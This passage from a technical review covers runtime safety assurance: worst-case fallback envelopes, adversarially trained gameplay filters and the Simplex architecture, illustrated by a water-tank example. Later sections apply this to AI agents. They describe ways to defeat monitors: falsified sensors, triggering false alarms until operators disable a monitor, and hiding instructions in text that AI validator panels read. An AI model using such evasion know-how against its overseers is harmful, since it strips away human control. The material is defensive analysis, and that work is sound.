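Restricting plans to well-covered regions avoids these dangerous first visits. If the tank's log covers depths from 40 to 80 cm, a planner that stays in this range can't reach the return pipe, but it also can't use the top of the tank for storage. The method in *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends simulated runs early where an ensemble's predictions disagree. On a simulated arm-reaching task, the method without this safeguard performed worse than the ordinary policy it was meant to improve. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (2026) also reports that targeted use of model uncertainty effectively reduces exploitation.

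This remedy has the best experimental support of those considered here, and the results with UNISafe suggest using coverage as a firm limit. But predictions can be wrong even for familiar transitions, as Seo and colleagues acknowledge. They also assume that no unknown disturbance appears during operation, and the diverted stream from the earlier examples violates that assumption at any depth. The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that policies learn only where the data support the model, but adds that passing such a check does not establish any real improvement.

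## Fallback envelopes computed for the worst case

An unknown disturbance, such as the diverted stream, can endanger the system even when the planner stays in familiar states. Designers can prepare for such a disturbance without predicting it. They choose a bound on the disturbance, treat the disturbance as an opponent, and compute the states from which the fallback controller can keep the system safe whatever the opponent does within the bound. These states and the bound together form the *fallback envelope*.

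### Permitted states and recoverable states

A system can be in the safe set (the set of permitted states) and still be unable to stay there. The *recoverable set* contains only the states from which the fallback can keep the system in the safe set from then on. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, use the example of a small car on a race track. (They call the permitted states the "constraint set" and use "safe set" for states that can be kept safe.) The car's speed limit is 1.5 metres per second, and it can brake at up to 1 metre per second squared. Suppose it is driving at full speed straight towards a barrier half a metre away. It is still on the track and within its speed limit, so its state is permitted. But braking takes more than a metre and the car can't turn quickly enough to miss the barrier, so no fallback can prevent the crash.

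### A game against the disturbance

Let x be the state, u the fallback's action, w the disturbance and f(x, u, w) the next state. The designer assumes that w always lies in some set W. A set of states C is *robust control invariant* if

for every x in C there is an action u such that f(x, u, w) is in C for every w in W.

The fallback must choose a single action that keeps the system in C under every disturbance in W. If C lies inside the safe set, always choosing such an action keeps the system safe permanently. The largest set with this property is often difficult to compute exactly, according to *Robust Safety Filter Synthesis for Quaternion Attitude Dynamics* (2025), so looking for a smaller set that a known control law can keep the system inside is more practical.

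Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs analysis computes the largest set by solving a game. Let g(x) be the safety margin in state x, which is negative outside the safe set. For overflow in the water tank, it is 100 − x. The value V(x) is the smallest margin that will ever occur, starting from x, if the controller tries to keep the margin large and the disturbance tries to make it small. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026) gives the equation for a system that moves in steps:

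V(x) = min{ g(x), max_u min_w V(f(x, u, w)) }.

The value can't exceed the current margin or the value after the next step, where the controller chooses the best u and the disturbance then takes the worst value w for that choice. The best possible fallback can recover from a state x if V(x) ≥ 0. A computer can solve the equation by starting with V = g and repeatedly applying the right-hand side, looking one step further ahead each time.

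In continuous time, f is the rate at which the state changes, and V also depends on the length t of the period considered. The equation becomes

min{ g(x) − V, max_u min_w ∇V · f(x, u, w) − ∂V/∂t } = 0, with V = g at t = 0.

The product ∇V · f is the rate at which the value V changes as the system moves. Either the smallest margin occurs now, so V equals g, or it occurs later, and the best moves of the controller and the disturbance determine how V changes as the period gets longer. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) points out that the disturbance may react to the controller's current action but can't foresee later ones. This small advantage makes the result cautious.

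### Where the tank's envelope ends

The tank's fallback removes 3 cm per step. If the inflow is at most 3 cm per step, the level can't rise while the fallback is running, so every depth up to 100 cm is recoverable. Even an adversary who knows the fallback's program and chooses a new inflow within that limit at every step can't make the tank overflow.

Inside this bound, no one needs to detect that the model is wrong. The main controller's proof allows an inflow of only 1 cm, so an inflow of 2 cm is a departure. A monitor with a noisy gauge might miss it for a long time, but the fallback can still handle it. The system still has to hand over control before the level gets too high, but this only requires knowing the depth, whatever is causing the rise.

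At an inflow of 4 cm, the level rises by 1 cm per step even with the fallback running. The tank overflows after 41 steps from 60 cm and after 101 steps from empty, so the recoverable set is empty. The guarantee already fails at 3.1 cm, but the level then takes 400 steps to rise from 60 to 100 cm, which may be long enough for someone to close the inlet. A fallback can therefore still gain time outside its envelope, even though a safe outcome is no longer guaranteed.

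If the fallback needs time to act, the recoverable set shrinks before it disappears. Suppose the drain takes two steps to open and nobody adds water in the meantime.

| Largest inflow per step | Highest recoverable depth, drain opens at once | Highest recoverable depth, drain takes two steps to open |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cm | 100 cm | 98 cm |
| 2 cm | 100 cm | 96 cm |
| 3 cm | 100 cm | 94 cm |
| 4 cm | none | none |

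A wider disturbance bound therefore reduces usable storage, because the main controller has to stop filling earlier. The loss is greater in a plant that amplifies deviations. If deviations grow by 10% per step, the fallback can correct 3 units per step, and the disturbance can add 2, then the largest recoverable deviation is 10, because 10 × 1.1 − 3 + 2 = 10. Raising the disturbance to 2.5 halves this limit to 5, and raising it to 3 reduces the limit to zero.

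*On the Limits of Robust Control Under Adversarial Disturbances* (2025) derives general conditions under which a disturbance is too large for any control policy to keep a system in its target set. These conditions depend on the plant's dynamics and on the size and shape of the state, action and disturbance sets. Designers can use them to rule out a fallback before trying to build it.

### Training an opponent

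Exact solutions are practical only for systems with up to about five or six state variables. A grid with 100 values for each of six variables has 10¹² points, and one for a four-legged robot with 36 variables would have 10⁷². For larger systems, researchers therefore train neural networks to play both sides of the game.

In *Gameplay Filters*, Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues (2024) trained a fallback for such a robot together with an adversary that could push any part of the robot's torso with up to 50 newtons of force. During operation, a computer simulates what would happen if the robot carried out its next planned action and then switched to the fallback while the adversary attacked. If the simulated robot reaches a stable stance within three seconds without falling, the filter allows the action. Otherwise the fallback takes over.

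They tested the filter on two real robots. In the first test, people pulled one of them, the S40, with a rope. In the second, the S40 crossed uneven ground that the training had not included. The "learned score" filter in the table uses a neural network's estimate of safety instead of simulating the game.

| Controller | Runs without a fall, pulling | Pulls withstood | Runs without a fall, uneven ground | Average time to cross uneven ground |
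|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0 of 10 | 6 of 16 | 5 of 10 | 16.4 s |
| Learned score | 4 of 10 | 22 of 28 | 5 of 10 | 33.5 s |
| Gameplay filter | 7 of 10 | 53 of 56 | 10 of 10 | 41.2 s |

With the gameplay filter, the weakest pull that made the robot fall peaked at 52.7 newtons, just above the bound. On the uneven ground, the filter prevented all falls, but the robot took two and a half times as long as in the successful runs without a filter. The second robot, the Go2, fell in 2 of 10 runs with the filter, both times under pulls of more than twice the bound. The manufacturer's walking controller did almost as well, with 3 falls.

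Filters that check every possible disturbance using an overestimate of the reachable states can be even more restrictive. Nguyen and colleagues cite an earlier study in which such a filter intervened five times as often as the least restrictive safe one. Like a wider bound, an overestimate makes the fallback guard against outcomes that can't happen.

In the robot trials, people pulled on a rope but did not search for the filter's weaknesses. In simulation, Nguyen and colleagues trained a separate adversary to defeat the finished filter. Over 1,000 games, the robot avoided falling in 84% to 89% of games against random forces, in 35% to 45% against adversaries trained to defeat other controllers, and in only 3% against the adversary trained to defeat this filter. Some of these games may have been impossible for any controller to win, but the high scores against random forces were still almost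 no guide to how the filter would do against an adaptive adversary.

The filter's errors are mostly missed attacks. If the simulated robot falls, the learned adversary has found an attack that works, at least in the simulator, so the filter has good reason to intervene. If the robot stays up, the adversary may have missed a better attack. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this and advise against relying on the method alone where failure would be catastrophic. Random disturbances cannot replace the adversary in training, because the chance of sampling the worst disturbance falls exponentially with the number of dimensions. A fallback trained against random forces could not withstand more than 43 newtons from one side, while one trained against an adversary withstood at least 100 newtons from every direction tested.

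Later work improves the training. The algorithm in *MAGICS* (2024) trained a fallback that kept a Go2 robot on its feet for 25 seconds while someone pulled it with forces that peaked above 120 newtons. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same algorithm to train a fallback against a hostile robot instead of an outside force. The algorithm converges to a *local* solution of the game, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy slightly, so an adversary with a completely different strategy might still win.

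### Keeping several models in play

When designers can list the ways their model might be wrong, they can express uncertainty more precisely than with a single bound. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) starts with several candidate models, each with its own safety proof. At every step, the learning controller may choose only actions that are safe according to all the remaining models. After the step, a monitor derived with ModelPlex removes any model that contradicts the observation. The system stays safe while it learns if the original set includes an accurate model and some action is always safe under all the remaining models.

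Suppose the tank's designers have two models, one without the undiscovered return pipe and one in which the pipe adds 2 cm per step above 90 cm. At 95 cm, the method of Fulton and Platzer lets the controller add only 2 cm instead of 4, because 95 + 2 + 1 + 2 = 100. The next reading shows an unexplained rise of 0 to 1 cm if there is no pipe or 2 to 3 cm if there is one, which eliminates one of the models. If there is no pipe, the controller can use its full range from then on. The system can therefore discover the pipe safely, whereas in the previous section it had to risk an overflow to do so.

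Fulton and Platzer tested their method on a simulated cruise control system in which an unknown factor changed how strongly the car accelerated. Over 1,000 training runs, their method caused no crashes, compared with 204 under an earlier method. They also provide ways to generate new models together with their proofs, for instance by adding noise or letting a stationary obstacle move in a circle.

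However, the factor in this test stayed constant during each run, and eliminating models recovers lost performance only if the environment can't change its behaviour later. If the return pipe has a valve, an adversary can keep it shut until the system has eliminated the model with the pipe, then open it. At 95 cm, the controller may now add 4 cm and overflow the tank. The theorem doesn't apply, because neither model was accurate. To restore the guarantee, the designers would have to include a model in which the pipe may open and close at any time. The system could never eliminate this model, however long the pipe stayed shut, so the 2 cm limit would be permanent.

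### Can anyone write down the right set?

Some critics argue that these methods can't be extended to the most important dangers in AI. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, points out that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that no complete symbolic description of physics, chemistry or biology exists. The software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars was formally guaranteed to be free of certain programming errors, but nobody proved that the rover would land safely. Dickson argues that predicting exactly how a new virus would affect people would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of one very simple cell's life. The necessary measurements are also missing. Researchers took years to map one-millionth of a human brain, and the map filled 1.4 petabytes. In the talk *Formal Verification is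 Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar objection and likens the work needed for such proofs about biology to a thousand years of progress.

Dalrymple and colleagues don't ask for exact predictions of everything, however. As with the limit on the tank's inflow, a set of possible behaviours can replace an exact theory if the proof covers them all. Dickson accepts that guarantees about rough approximations over short periods may be possible, and a useful fallback envelope can rely on such a guarantee.

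A worst-case fallback works when an adversary can act only through a quantity with a known physical limit, and the fallback can handle anything up to that limit. If all the water enters the tank through a pipe that carries at most 3 cm per step, the designers don't need to know who controls the pipe or why. Nguyen and colleagues make the same point about lifts, which engineers certify for all loads up to the limit, not for 95% of them. They recommend that anyone who finds a worst-case fallback too cautious leave out of the bound any condition the designers don't care about. This is reasonable if a failure under that condition would be harmless, but if the designers leave it out because it seems unlikely, an adversary has a reason to bring it about.

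A computed set can also omit the adversary's move because the model of the adversary is too simple. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, 2022) describes a safety system built for one-tenth-scale racing cars. The system computes everywhere the protected car could go over a short period and switches to a safety controller if this region overlaps with an obstacle or with the region where an opposing car could be. It assumes that the opposing car keeps a constant speed and direction. An opponent that swerves with an acceleration of 4 metres per second squared is half a metre from its predicted position after half a second, and the proof doesn't cover any resulting collision.

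Including every possible manoeuvre solves this problem but may prohibit too much. With an acceleration of up to 4 metres per second squared in any direction, the opponent could be anywhere within 2 metres of its predicted position after one second and within 8 metres after two. On a narrow track, this region soon covers the full width, so the system could never prove that overtaking is safe. Musau and colleagues note that a system that always uses its safety controller is easy to design but may lose the performance it was built for.

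For some of the harms that concern Dickson, there may be no useful set between these extremes. His example is proving that a chatbot's answer won't contribute to misinformation. The recipient might post it on social media, put it in a political speech or email it to a stranger, and even a true statement can mislead out of context. If the set includes everything that people might do with an answer, almost every answer has some harmful consequence, and a chatbot is provably safe only if it says nothing. If the set leaves out some uses, an adversary can choose one of them.

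A narrower specification may avoid the need to model people. A commenter on Dickson's essay objected that proposals for DNA synthesis machines don't require simulating the human body, only proving that the machine can't produce *certain* pathogens. Such a proof is far more plausible because it concerns the machine's output, but it gives no protection against a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list of prohibited sequences. Narrowing the specification therefore moves the problem of anticipating the adversary from the world model to the list.

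Dickson also asks how anyone would know that a machine matches the one in the proof, and concludes that guarantees about physical systems would require continuous, intensive inspection. In the tank example, if an adversary may have partly blocked the drain, so that it removes between 1 and 3 cm per step, the fallback envelope holds only for an inflow of up to 1 cm. If he may have blocked it completely, the envelope allows no inflow. The designers can accept the smaller envelope or inspect the drain often enough to justify the original figure. If they tried to allow for every kind of tampering, no fallback could be verified.

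### When the fallback shares the error

A fallback is least useful when it depends on the same false assumption as the main controller. Suppose the tank's designers don't know about the return pipe and calculate, correctly within their model, that the fallback can handle an inflow of 3 cm from any depth. An OOD detector raises an alarm at 95 cm and the fallback takes over immediately. With 3 cm of inflow and another 2 cm from the pipe, the level rises by 2 cm per step and the tank overflows after three steps. The true recoverable set ends at 90 cm, where the pipe begins to add water. The detector worked as intended, but the fallback's envelope wrongly included depths above 90 cm because the model omitted the pipe.

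Learned fallbacks are especially prone to this, because they often learn in the same simulator the safety filter uses. That is probably why the LatentSafe filter made one policy fail more often in the block-pulling test. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) extends the game against a worst-case disturbance to learned world models. This can make the fallback more robust to disturbances the model can represent. But both players act inside the model, so neither can learn about an effect the model leaves out.

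A generous bound on one kind of disturbance can sometimes cover a different kind of error. The gameplay filter's simulator contained only flat ground, yet the robot completed all ten runs on uneven ground, perhaps because a sudden change in footing affects its balance much like a push. Designers can't rely on this, since a large allowance for one kind of disturbance doesn't limit the others. They have better reason to trust a fallback that needs fewer assumptions. An overflow pipe at 95 cm, for example, works without a gauge, software or knowledge of where the water comes from, as long as it is wide enough and stays open.

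### Systems with no safe resting state

Draining the tank is an attractive fallback because an empty tank can stay empty. The review *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) calls the corresponding goal for vehicles a "minimal-risk condition", which the fallback must reach in a limited time without violating safety on the way. A car parked at the roadside may qualify, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and a power-grid controller can't switch the grid off without causing the harm it is supposed to prevent.

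A system with a safe resting state may sometimes be unable to reach it. In *Winning a Won Game* (2026), a four-legged robot has to jump across a 25 cm gap, and in simulation an adversary pushes it with up to 30 newtons. Once the robot is in the air, the fallback can't return it to a stable stance on the near side, so the filter has to check before the jump that a safe landing will be possible. A filter that only required the robot to reach the far side often got it there, but left it at risk of falling during or after landing. The paper's filter also requires the robot to stay safe afterwards, and it succeeded significantly more often.

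If a system has no resting state, the fallback has to keep controlling it, which usually requires measurements. The planning method in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) always keeps a route to a set of recovery states available, as long as the error in the estimate of the current state stays within a stated bound. That bound covers the perception system's errors in normal conditions, but an attacker who falsifies the sensors may cause larger ones.

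The tank has the same problem if its water cools a machine and the depth has to stay between 40 and 100 cm. With no inflow, a fallback that always removes 3 cm per step would take the level from 80 cm to below 40 cm in 14 steps. The fallback therefore has to read the gauge to know when to stop draining, so an adversary who controls the gauge can make it drain too much or too little.

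## The Simplex architecture: switching to a verified backup controller

A fallback controller can help only if it takes over while the system is still in the recoverable set. The *Simplex architecture*, the standard design for this handover, combines an untrusted high-performance controller, a verified fallback controller, and a decision module that switches between them. Musau and colleagues compare it to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes, where the student may drive as long as the instructor can step in.

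Al-Eryani traces the design to a 1998 proposal by Seto, Sha and two co-authors for safely upgrading control software while a plant is running. Sha generalized the idea in 2001 in "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008) summarizes Simplex as combining two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of the first while gaining the features of the second.

Sorting a list illustrates the principle. A fast, unverified program sorts the list, and a simple program checks that the result is in order and contains the same items. If the check fails, a slow but verified program sorts the original list again, so the output is correct whatever the fast program does. A physical plant can't always be returned to its original state in this way. If a controller wrongly adds water to a tank, the water is still there when the check fails, so the decision module has to predict the effects of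 the controller's commands before they are carried out.

### One control cycle

In each cycle, the untrusted controller reads the state and proposes an action. The decision module checks where the action could lead. If the check passes, the action goes to the plant. Otherwise, the fallback chooses the action.

*A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2017) states the check in two parts for systems with several pairs of controllers. For a single pair, every state the plant could reach before the next decision must be safe, and every state it could be in at that decision must be recoverable. Recoverability is required because the plant could otherwise end up in a safe state from which no fallback could keep it safe. Checking only the states at the next decision would also let the plant leave the safe set briefly and return.

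Suppose the fallback for the water tank can act without delay. At 92 cm, the learned controller proposes to add 4 cm. With up to 1 cm of inflow, the level can reach 97 cm, so the action passes. If the controller proposes another 4 cm at 97 cm, the level could reach 102 cm, so the fallback takes over and removes 3 cm.

A simpler method checks only the current state, not the proposed action. Designers shrink the recoverable set by the furthest the state can move in one time step, and the system switches to the backup controller whenever the state is outside the smaller set. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls this a common technique. It is quick to compute but more cautious, because it assumes the worst action at every step.

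### Where the tank's trigger has to be

Real switches take time. Suppose the tank's gauge reports once per step, the decision module needs a second step to process the reading, and the switch needs a third to take effect. Up to three steps of learned control can then pass between the last quiet reading and the fallback's first action. Each raises the level by at most 5 cm, 4 from the controller and 1 from the inflow. The trigger must therefore be at

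100 − 3 × (4 + 1) = 85 cm.

Slower monitoring lowers the trigger further because the age of the estimated state adds to the delay, as in Al-Eryani's network. If the tank's monitor combined four readings, the delay would grow by three steps and the trigger would fall to 70 cm. A total delay of 20 steps would lower the trigger to zero. Many of the statistical monitors in earlier sections needed far more than 20 steps to detect a departure, so they can't replace a trigger based on depth.

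The calculation depends on the 1 cm bound on inflow. If the true inflow is 2 cm, the level can rise by 6 cm per step and reach 85 + 18 = 103 cm before the fallback acts. The fallback removes 3 cm per step, so it can offset an inflow of up to 3 cm, but it starts too late. The trigger would have to be at 79 cm to protect the tank against a 3 cm inflow before the switch as well.

A false gauge reading does more damage. If an adversary has hidden 15 cm of water, the tank can already be full when the reading reaches 85 cm, and the learned controller may still have three steps to run. A trigger at 70 cm would compensate for only 15 cm of hidden water, and the adversary from the earlier example can hide another 15 cm in ten more steps.

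### What the safety theorem assumes

Under the Simplex safety theorem, a system that starts inside its trigger boundary stays in the safe set permanently, whatever the untrusted controller does within its physical limits. While the state is inside the boundary, the margin for delay ensures that it will still be recoverable by the time the fallback could act. Once the state crosses the boundary, the fallback takes over from a recoverable state and keeps the system safe.

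This argument depends on four assumptions. The decision module must have the true state, or an estimate of it within a stated error. The model must correctly bound how far the state can move during the switching delay. The decision module must work as verified, and the fallback must keep every state classed as recoverable safe. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) stresses that the decision module and the fallback must both run correctly in every control cycle. An operating system fault that crashes either one removes the guarantee, even if both programs are free of errors.

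Each of the four kinds of adversary from the first section can defeat at least one assumption.

| Adversary | Example in the tank | Assumption that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Changes real conditions | Diverts a stream, so that the inflow is 2 cm per step | Correct dynamics during the delay (above 3 cm, also a working fallback) |
| Falsifies measurements | Makes the gauge read 15 cm too low | True state |
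| Alters the plant or its hardware | Blocks the drain, or tampers with the decision module's processor | Working fallback, or uncorrupted decision module |
| Optimizes inside the controller | Stores water just below the trigger, close to the undiscovered return pipe | Correct dynamics during the delay |

In the last case, the pipe adds 2 cm per step above 90 cm. Starting from a quiet reading of 85 cm, the level can rise to 90, 95 and then 102 cm before the fallback acts. A reward for storing water favors controllers that keep the level where the model's error matters, although the optimizer doesn't create that error.

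The fallback may also depend on other components. Phan and colleagues describe a rover whose mission planner switches to a fallback when the battery runs low, sending the rover back to the last power station it visited. This is safe only if the navigation system gets the rover there within a certain energy budget. The navigation system's own fallback guarantees this but its untrusted controller does not, so the planner and the navigation system have to switch together. If an adversary blocked only the navigation system's switch, the rover could run out of power even though the planner had switched in time.

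### Checking a backup plan during operation

Verifying a fallback in advance can be difficult, especially for nonlinear systems. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes two approaches. One puts most of the work into verifying the fallback, the boundary and the switching logic. Its example of a fallback is the fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre of Auto GCAS, which keeps military aircraft from flying into the ground. The other requires no proof about the fallback controller; the system instead keeps its most recently computed safe trajectory ready and can return to it at any time.

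*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) develops the second approach. The learned controller proposes an action, and an unverified backup controller extends it into a plan, a list of commands that begins with that action. The decision module accepts the plan only if it is *permanently safe*, meaning that the system stays within its limits while it carries out the commands and then repeats the last one forever, under every disturbance the model allows. An accepted plan replaces the stored one. If the plan fails the check, or the check takes too long, the decision module keeps the stored plan. Either way, it then carries out the first command of the stored plan.

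In the tank, again without a switching delay, a plan made at 92 cm might add 4 cm once and then drain 3 cm per step forever. The level can reach 97 cm before it falls, so the decision module accepts the plan and adds the water. At 97 cm, a new plan that begins by adding 4 cm fails the check, so the decision module carries out the next command of the old plan, which is to drain.

Mehmood and colleagues prove safety by induction. The system starts with a permanently safe plan, and the decision module replaces it only with another permanently safe plan, so the system stays safe even if both controllers are wrong. A module that rejected every new plan would also be safe, but useless. A second theorem therefore shows that the learned controller keeps full control if all its actions are recoverable, the backup controller finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the decision module accepts every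 safe plan.

In the first case study, simulated robots start on a circle and must cross to the opposite side without coming within 1.7 units of each other. Mehmood and colleagues deliberately made both controllers unreliable by cutting short their planning optimization. With seven robots, the backup controller produced a plan at step 11 in which two paths crossed. The decision module rejected it, and the previous plan brought the robots to safety. With twelve robots, the module rejected plans on ten occasions, and every robot still reached its target. The smallest separation was 1.724 units. Allowing for bounded sensor errors or disturbances increased the checking time to only about 2 milliseconds, while each time step lasts 0.3 seconds.

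The second case study simulates groups of F-16 aircraft flying towards each other across a circle. The backup controller consists of neural networks compressed from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. ACAS Xu was designed to handle several intruders, but most analysis has covered only two aircraft. Mehmood and colleagues required a horizontal separation of 1,500 feet, whereas a near mid-air collision means a separation below 500 feet.

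| Number of aircraft | Closest distance with the neural networks alone | Closest distance with Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | two aircraft collide | 1,500.5 ft |

Black-Box Simplex improved performance in the case with four aircraft. The networks alone were safe but turned the aircraft far off their routes, while Black-Box Simplex interfered only as much as the 1,500-foot limit required.

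A half-foot margin is enough only when the model is nearly perfect. In these tests, the decision module predicted the aircraft's movements with the same model that simulated them, so the aircraft could not depart from the model. A real aircraft that deviated slightly could violate the 1,500-foot limit, although it would still have 1,000 feet before a near collision. Stored plans are also more vulnerable to a wrong model than an ordinary fallback is, because they are fixed lists of commands and cannot use new measurements to correct some of the error, as an ordinary fallback can.

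Computing time sets another limit. On a laptop, the simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft, so checking a 60-second plan for 15 aircraft one after another would take about 16 seconds. But the controllers choose a new action every two seconds. With a separate processor for each aircraft, the check would take about one second. If a check finishes late, the system remains safe as long as the stored plan is safe, but an adversary who can slow the computer down can keep the system on that plan.

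### Error rates and adversaries

The theorems above assume a decision module that makes no mistakes, but some guarantees allow for a monitor with known error rates. As Al-Eryani reports, Kaczmarek (2026) treats the monitor as a sensor that misses some dangers, raises some false alarms and responds after a random delay. Given measured values for all three, he bounds the probability of failure over a limited period.

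Suppose a plant comes close to its limits 100 times a year, and the monitor misses one such event in 1,000. The probability of at least one miss in a year is then at most 100 × 0.001, or 10%. This figure may be useful for chance events, but an adversary can repeat an event that the monitor misses. Al-Eryani argues that an adversary has no rate at all, since no measured frequency of errors can be used to predict how often the adversary will make an unsafe course of events indistinguishable from a safe one.

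*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* calibrates its monitor on recorded runs, which bounds the share of failures the monitor misses if new runs come from the same distribution. If they don't, the bound gets worse as the total variation distance between the two distributions grows. At the maximum distance of 1, it allows the monitor to miss every failure. To know the bound under attack, a defender would have to know how far the adversary will shift the distribution, which the adversary can choose.

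### Forcing the switch

An adversary who can't make the system unsafe may still be able to trigger the fallback, and one who can, in Al-Eryani's words, "owns the switch". For the tank, the adversary could do this by briefly diverting a stream or making the gauge read 86 cm once. The theorem still holds during such an attack, but the tank no longer stores water as its operators intended.

An adversary may force a switch simply to stop a service, such as deliveries, or to prepare for something worse, such as handing control to a fallback he has already damaged. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) gives a robot four fallbacks, in order: a certified stop, a short reverse to the last good state, a search for new plans, and a request for a human to take over by remote control. An adversary who can repeatedly defeat the first three can use up the operators' time. The paper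 requires developers to report how often the robot reaches each stage alongside its collision rate, since a robot that is safe only because it constantly stops is not useful. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) includes the mission in the check itself, testing whether a command avoids restricted areas and still leaves the vehicle able to reach its checkpoints within its remaining budget.

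Even without an attack, monitors can interrupt a system more often than their designers expect. *RESCUE* (2026) examines monitors for robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions into movements. One monitor, tuned to raise false alarms on 5% of runs, raised them on 26.5%. Another raised them on only 2.3%, but acting on its alarms still led to an estimated net loss. A third tended to raise its alarm too late for stopping to save much time. Its AUROC was 0.979, but all the failed runs had lasted the full 220 steps, so run length identified the failures. Without that information, the AUROC was 0.637.

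Frequent false alarms give operators a reason to ignore or disable the monitor. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites earlier work on AI agents that use software tools, in which formal monitors caught most attacks but also raised alarms on 29.3% of harmless runs. If one run in 1,000 were an attack and the monitor caught them all, only about one alarm in 300 would be genuine. He and Yu (2026), in *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, warn that people who review dozens of harmless requests an hour start to approve them carelessly, though they offer no measurements. An adversary can trigger false alarms until someone raises the threshold or switches the monitor off, after which the safety theorem no longer applies.

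### Giving control back

If a system never returns control to the learned controller, a single false alarm ends normal operation. If it returns control immediately, it may switch back and forth rapidly. The usual compromise is to wait until the danger has clearly passed, but waiting also helps an attacker. If the tank's switching logic requires ten quiet readings in a row before returning control, an adversary who falsifies every tenth reading can keep the fallback running permanently. With immediate return, each false reading would interrupt normal operation for only a step or so.

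Black-Box Simplex returns control as soon as a new plan passes the check, which Mehmood and colleagues call reverse switching. This happened repeatedly in the test with twelve robots. The same theorem guarantees the safety of the return and of every other step, but only if the model is right.

Returning control to the learned controller requires a stricter rule after a departure from the model. Suppose an adversary has raised the tank's inflow to 2 cm per step, and a consistency monitor has triggered the fallback at 85 cm. The fallback lowers the level by 1 cm per step, so the level reaches 70 cm after 15 steps. A rule based only on depth would then return control, although the inflow is still outside the model. A working consistency monitor would raise the alarm again one step later, but if the adversary can suppress that alarm, the level can climb to 103 cm. Every return of control gives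 the adversary another attempt. After an alarm about the model, the operators should therefore close off the stream, or lower the trigger to 82 cm to allow for the larger inflow, before they restart the learned controller.

Neural Simplex, a 2020 variant for neural-network controllers, retrains the network during operation so that the network can resume control. Mehmood and colleagues note that it still needs a fallback verified in advance. Retraining after each switch also lets the network adapt to the decision module, which carries the same risk as training a policy against a monitor.

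### Simplex for AI agents

Several proposals from 2026 apply the Simplex pattern to *foundation models*, large models, such as language models, that developers adapt to many tasks. Those closest to the original design deal with physical machines. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues use the pattern for autonomous systems that rely on deep learning in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety* (2026). *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, by Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), sets out a research agenda in which a foundation model may interpret camera images and suggest plans but never controls a vehicle directly. The model also helps build an explicit description of objects and their relations, and a Simplex layer with a verified controller oversees the vehicle's actions. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that perception errors carry over into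 this description. The decision module may therefore reason correctly from a wrong position for a pedestrian, which violates the assumption that it receives the true state.

Agents that work with software or give advice lack most of what the theorem requires. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) observes that current systems have more and more safety checks but typically no certified operating region and no verified fallback with a formally specified switching condition. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) treats as an open question how to adapt such methods to language models, whose failures come from faulty reasoning and ignored protocols rather than broken hardware. *ADMITBench* (2026), a benchmark for industrial advice from language models, borrows only the separation of roles, in which the model proposes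 an action and an independent evaluator decides whether it is admissible. Its documentation states that it does not inherit the formal guarantees of Simplex.

He and Yu's system for cloud computing is among the more developed proposals. In one of their examples, an agent must free up disk space and finds a folder named "active" on a backup volume. It assumes the name refers to backups still in progress and deletes the folder, which holds the only usable restore points. The command is valid, and the agent has permission to run it. In this section's terms, a single action has taken the system out of its recoverable set, so a check afterwards would be too late.

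Their system therefore sends each proposed change to a panel of AI validators, which have different underlying models and roles, such as security auditor or database administrator. A trusted gate carries out the change only if enough of them approve. In tests based on 500 scenarios, the share of unsafe changes that got through fell from 18.5% with a single validator to 0.3% with the panel. The panel added a median delay of 1.45 to 4.12 seconds, depending on the risk level.

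This is a large improvement, but it was measured on prepared scenarios and depends on the validators making different mistakes. If three validators each approved 18.5% of unsafe changes independently, all three would approve about 0.6%, but the figure would stay at 18.5% if they all made the same mistakes. He and Yu recognize this problem and assume a high correlation between validators from the same model family unless they have better evidence. Their threat model also includes an attacker who hides instructions in the material that the validators read. Such an attacker would look for text that misleads the whole panel, and the 0.3% error rate doesn't measure how often the attacker would find it.

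Some designs lack this diversity. *The Verifier Tax* (2026) compares agents with and without a verification stage. In its three-stage designs, a single language model plans, acts and verifies under different instructions. Such a verifier may catch careless errors, but it can share the planner's misconceptions, and it is not a verified decision module in the theorem's sense.

Rejecting a change works as a fallback only when doing nothing is safe. If a disk is about to fill up and stop a hospital's database, an adversary can cause the outage by getting every proposed repair rejected.

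Software agents have a switching delay too, because files and settings can change between the check and the action. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* studies guards that look for such changes just before an agent acts. It compares paired scenarios to separate changes that make the action wrong from changes that don't matter. A guard that blocks the action after any change protects better against an attacker who alters something important at the last moment, but it also lets anyone who can make trivial edits stop the agent at will.

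## Designing as if a layer has already been compromised

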